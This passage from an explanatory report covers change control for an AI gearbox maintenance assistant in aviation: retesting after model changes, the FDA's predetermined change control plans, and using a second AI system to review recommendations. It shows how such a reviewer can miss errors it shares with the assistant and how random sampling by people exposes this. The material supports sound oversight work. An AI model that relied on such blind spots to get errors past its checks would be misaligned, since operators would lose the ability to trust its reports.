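Repeating every test after each change would take too much time, but without any retesting, the original trial would not show whether the changed model still works. Change control is the procedure for deciding which tests each change requires, who approves the result and how to return to the previous version. For the gearbox assistant, it might look like this.

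| Change | Tests before use |
|---|---|
| New model version | All trials again, including those with planners |
| New instructions or settings for the same model | Known faults, and requests with one detail changed |
| Revised manual | Questions about every changed limit, on each affected gearbox |
| Security fix or new server | Recorded requests again, compared with the old answers |
| New gearbox type or operating region | A new trial with data from that type or region |
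| New screen layout | A trial with planners |

OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to both the current and new models and compare their answers before switching. This shows where the answers differ, but the operator needs cases with known outcomes to tell which answer is right.

It should also look beyond the totals. Suppose the old version of an image tool finds 290 of 300 test cracks and the new one finds 294. The new version may have found nine cracks that the old one missed and missed five that the old one found. If all five are at the same joint, the airline would lose protection there in exchange for small gains elsewhere. The testers should examine every crack that only the old version found before anyone approves the change.

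The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal version of this procedure for medical devices, some of which use AI to read scans. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan when it seeks approval for a device. The FDA's final guidance of December 2024 on AI devices describes three parts of the plan: a list of the changes the manufacturer expects to make; the methods for collecting data and for retraining, testing and releasing each change, including the results a new version must achieve; and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, separately and together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again if it follows the plan. It must apply again for any other significant change.

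A plan for the gearbox assistant's vibration model could let the developer retrain it each year on new recordings from the same gearbox type. The new version would have to find all 29 faults in a hidden test set and raise no more false alarms than the old one. Using the model for a second gearbox type, or for deferrals of 100 hours instead of 50, would need new approval.

The arrangement narrows the rules gap because the authority examines the procedure once instead of examining every version. Aviation authorities already do something similar when they accept a procedure that lets an operator amend its maintenance programme. The testing gap remains because the developer still needs 29 hidden faults every year.

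The FDA's approach is a poor fit for a rented language model. An airline cannot list the changes in advance if it doesn't know what the supplier will alter, and the supplier's recommended replacement may be a different model altogether. The airline can plan its own tests, but it has to treat each new version as a new product. It is also unclear who would authorise the plan, because no authority approves purely advisory tools.

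### Using AI to check AI

A second AI system can read 2,000 recommendations a day, even if people cannot. Unlike an inspector, it does not get tired or become less attentive because errors are rare. Some companies already use AI for related paperwork. Ryan reports that the finalists in an EASA competition in September 2026 included one system that analyses safety reports and another that helps engineers show compliance with regulations. The compliance system could increase authorities' workload if applicants can write documents faster than officials can read them.

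Suppose 20 of the 2,000 recommendations contain a serious error. An AI reviewer flags 80% of those, missing four errors a day, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound recommendations. People then examine 16 real errors and 99 false alarms, which takes about 29 hours instead of 500.

Now suppose that half of the 20 daily errors come from an outdated page in the search index, and that the reviewer uses the same index. The reviewer misses all ten of those errors and catches eight of the other ten, so 12 errors a day get through. If the supplier had tested the reviewer only by inserting random mistakes into good recommendations, the supplier could still honestly report a detection rate of 80%.

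People can tell the difference by checking a random sample of the recommendations that the reviewer passed. Checking 50 a day takes another 12.5 hours. In a month, they would find about three errors if the reviewer worked as advertised, and nine or ten if it relied on the same outdated page. The checkers must work from the original records, and their conclusions must be corrected when gearbox inspections show they were wrong. Adding a third AI system to check the second would only postpone the need for this evidence.

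The choice of reviewer also matters, because some language models grade answers poorly and different models can share the same weaknesses. Ordinary programs are still better at checking deadlines and numerical limits. A language model is more useful for questions that are hard to write as rules, such as whether a technician's free-text note contradicts the recommendation.

AI review therefore narrows the review gap but widens the testing gap, because the operator now has two models to test. Under the principle EASA proposed in September, the reviewer would itself need qualification if people relied on its approval without checking. The supplier will also retire the reviewer at some point. The operator should not replace the assistant and its reviewer at the same time, because if the number of flagged recommendations then fell by half, nobody could tell whether the new assistant was better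 or the new reviewer was worse.
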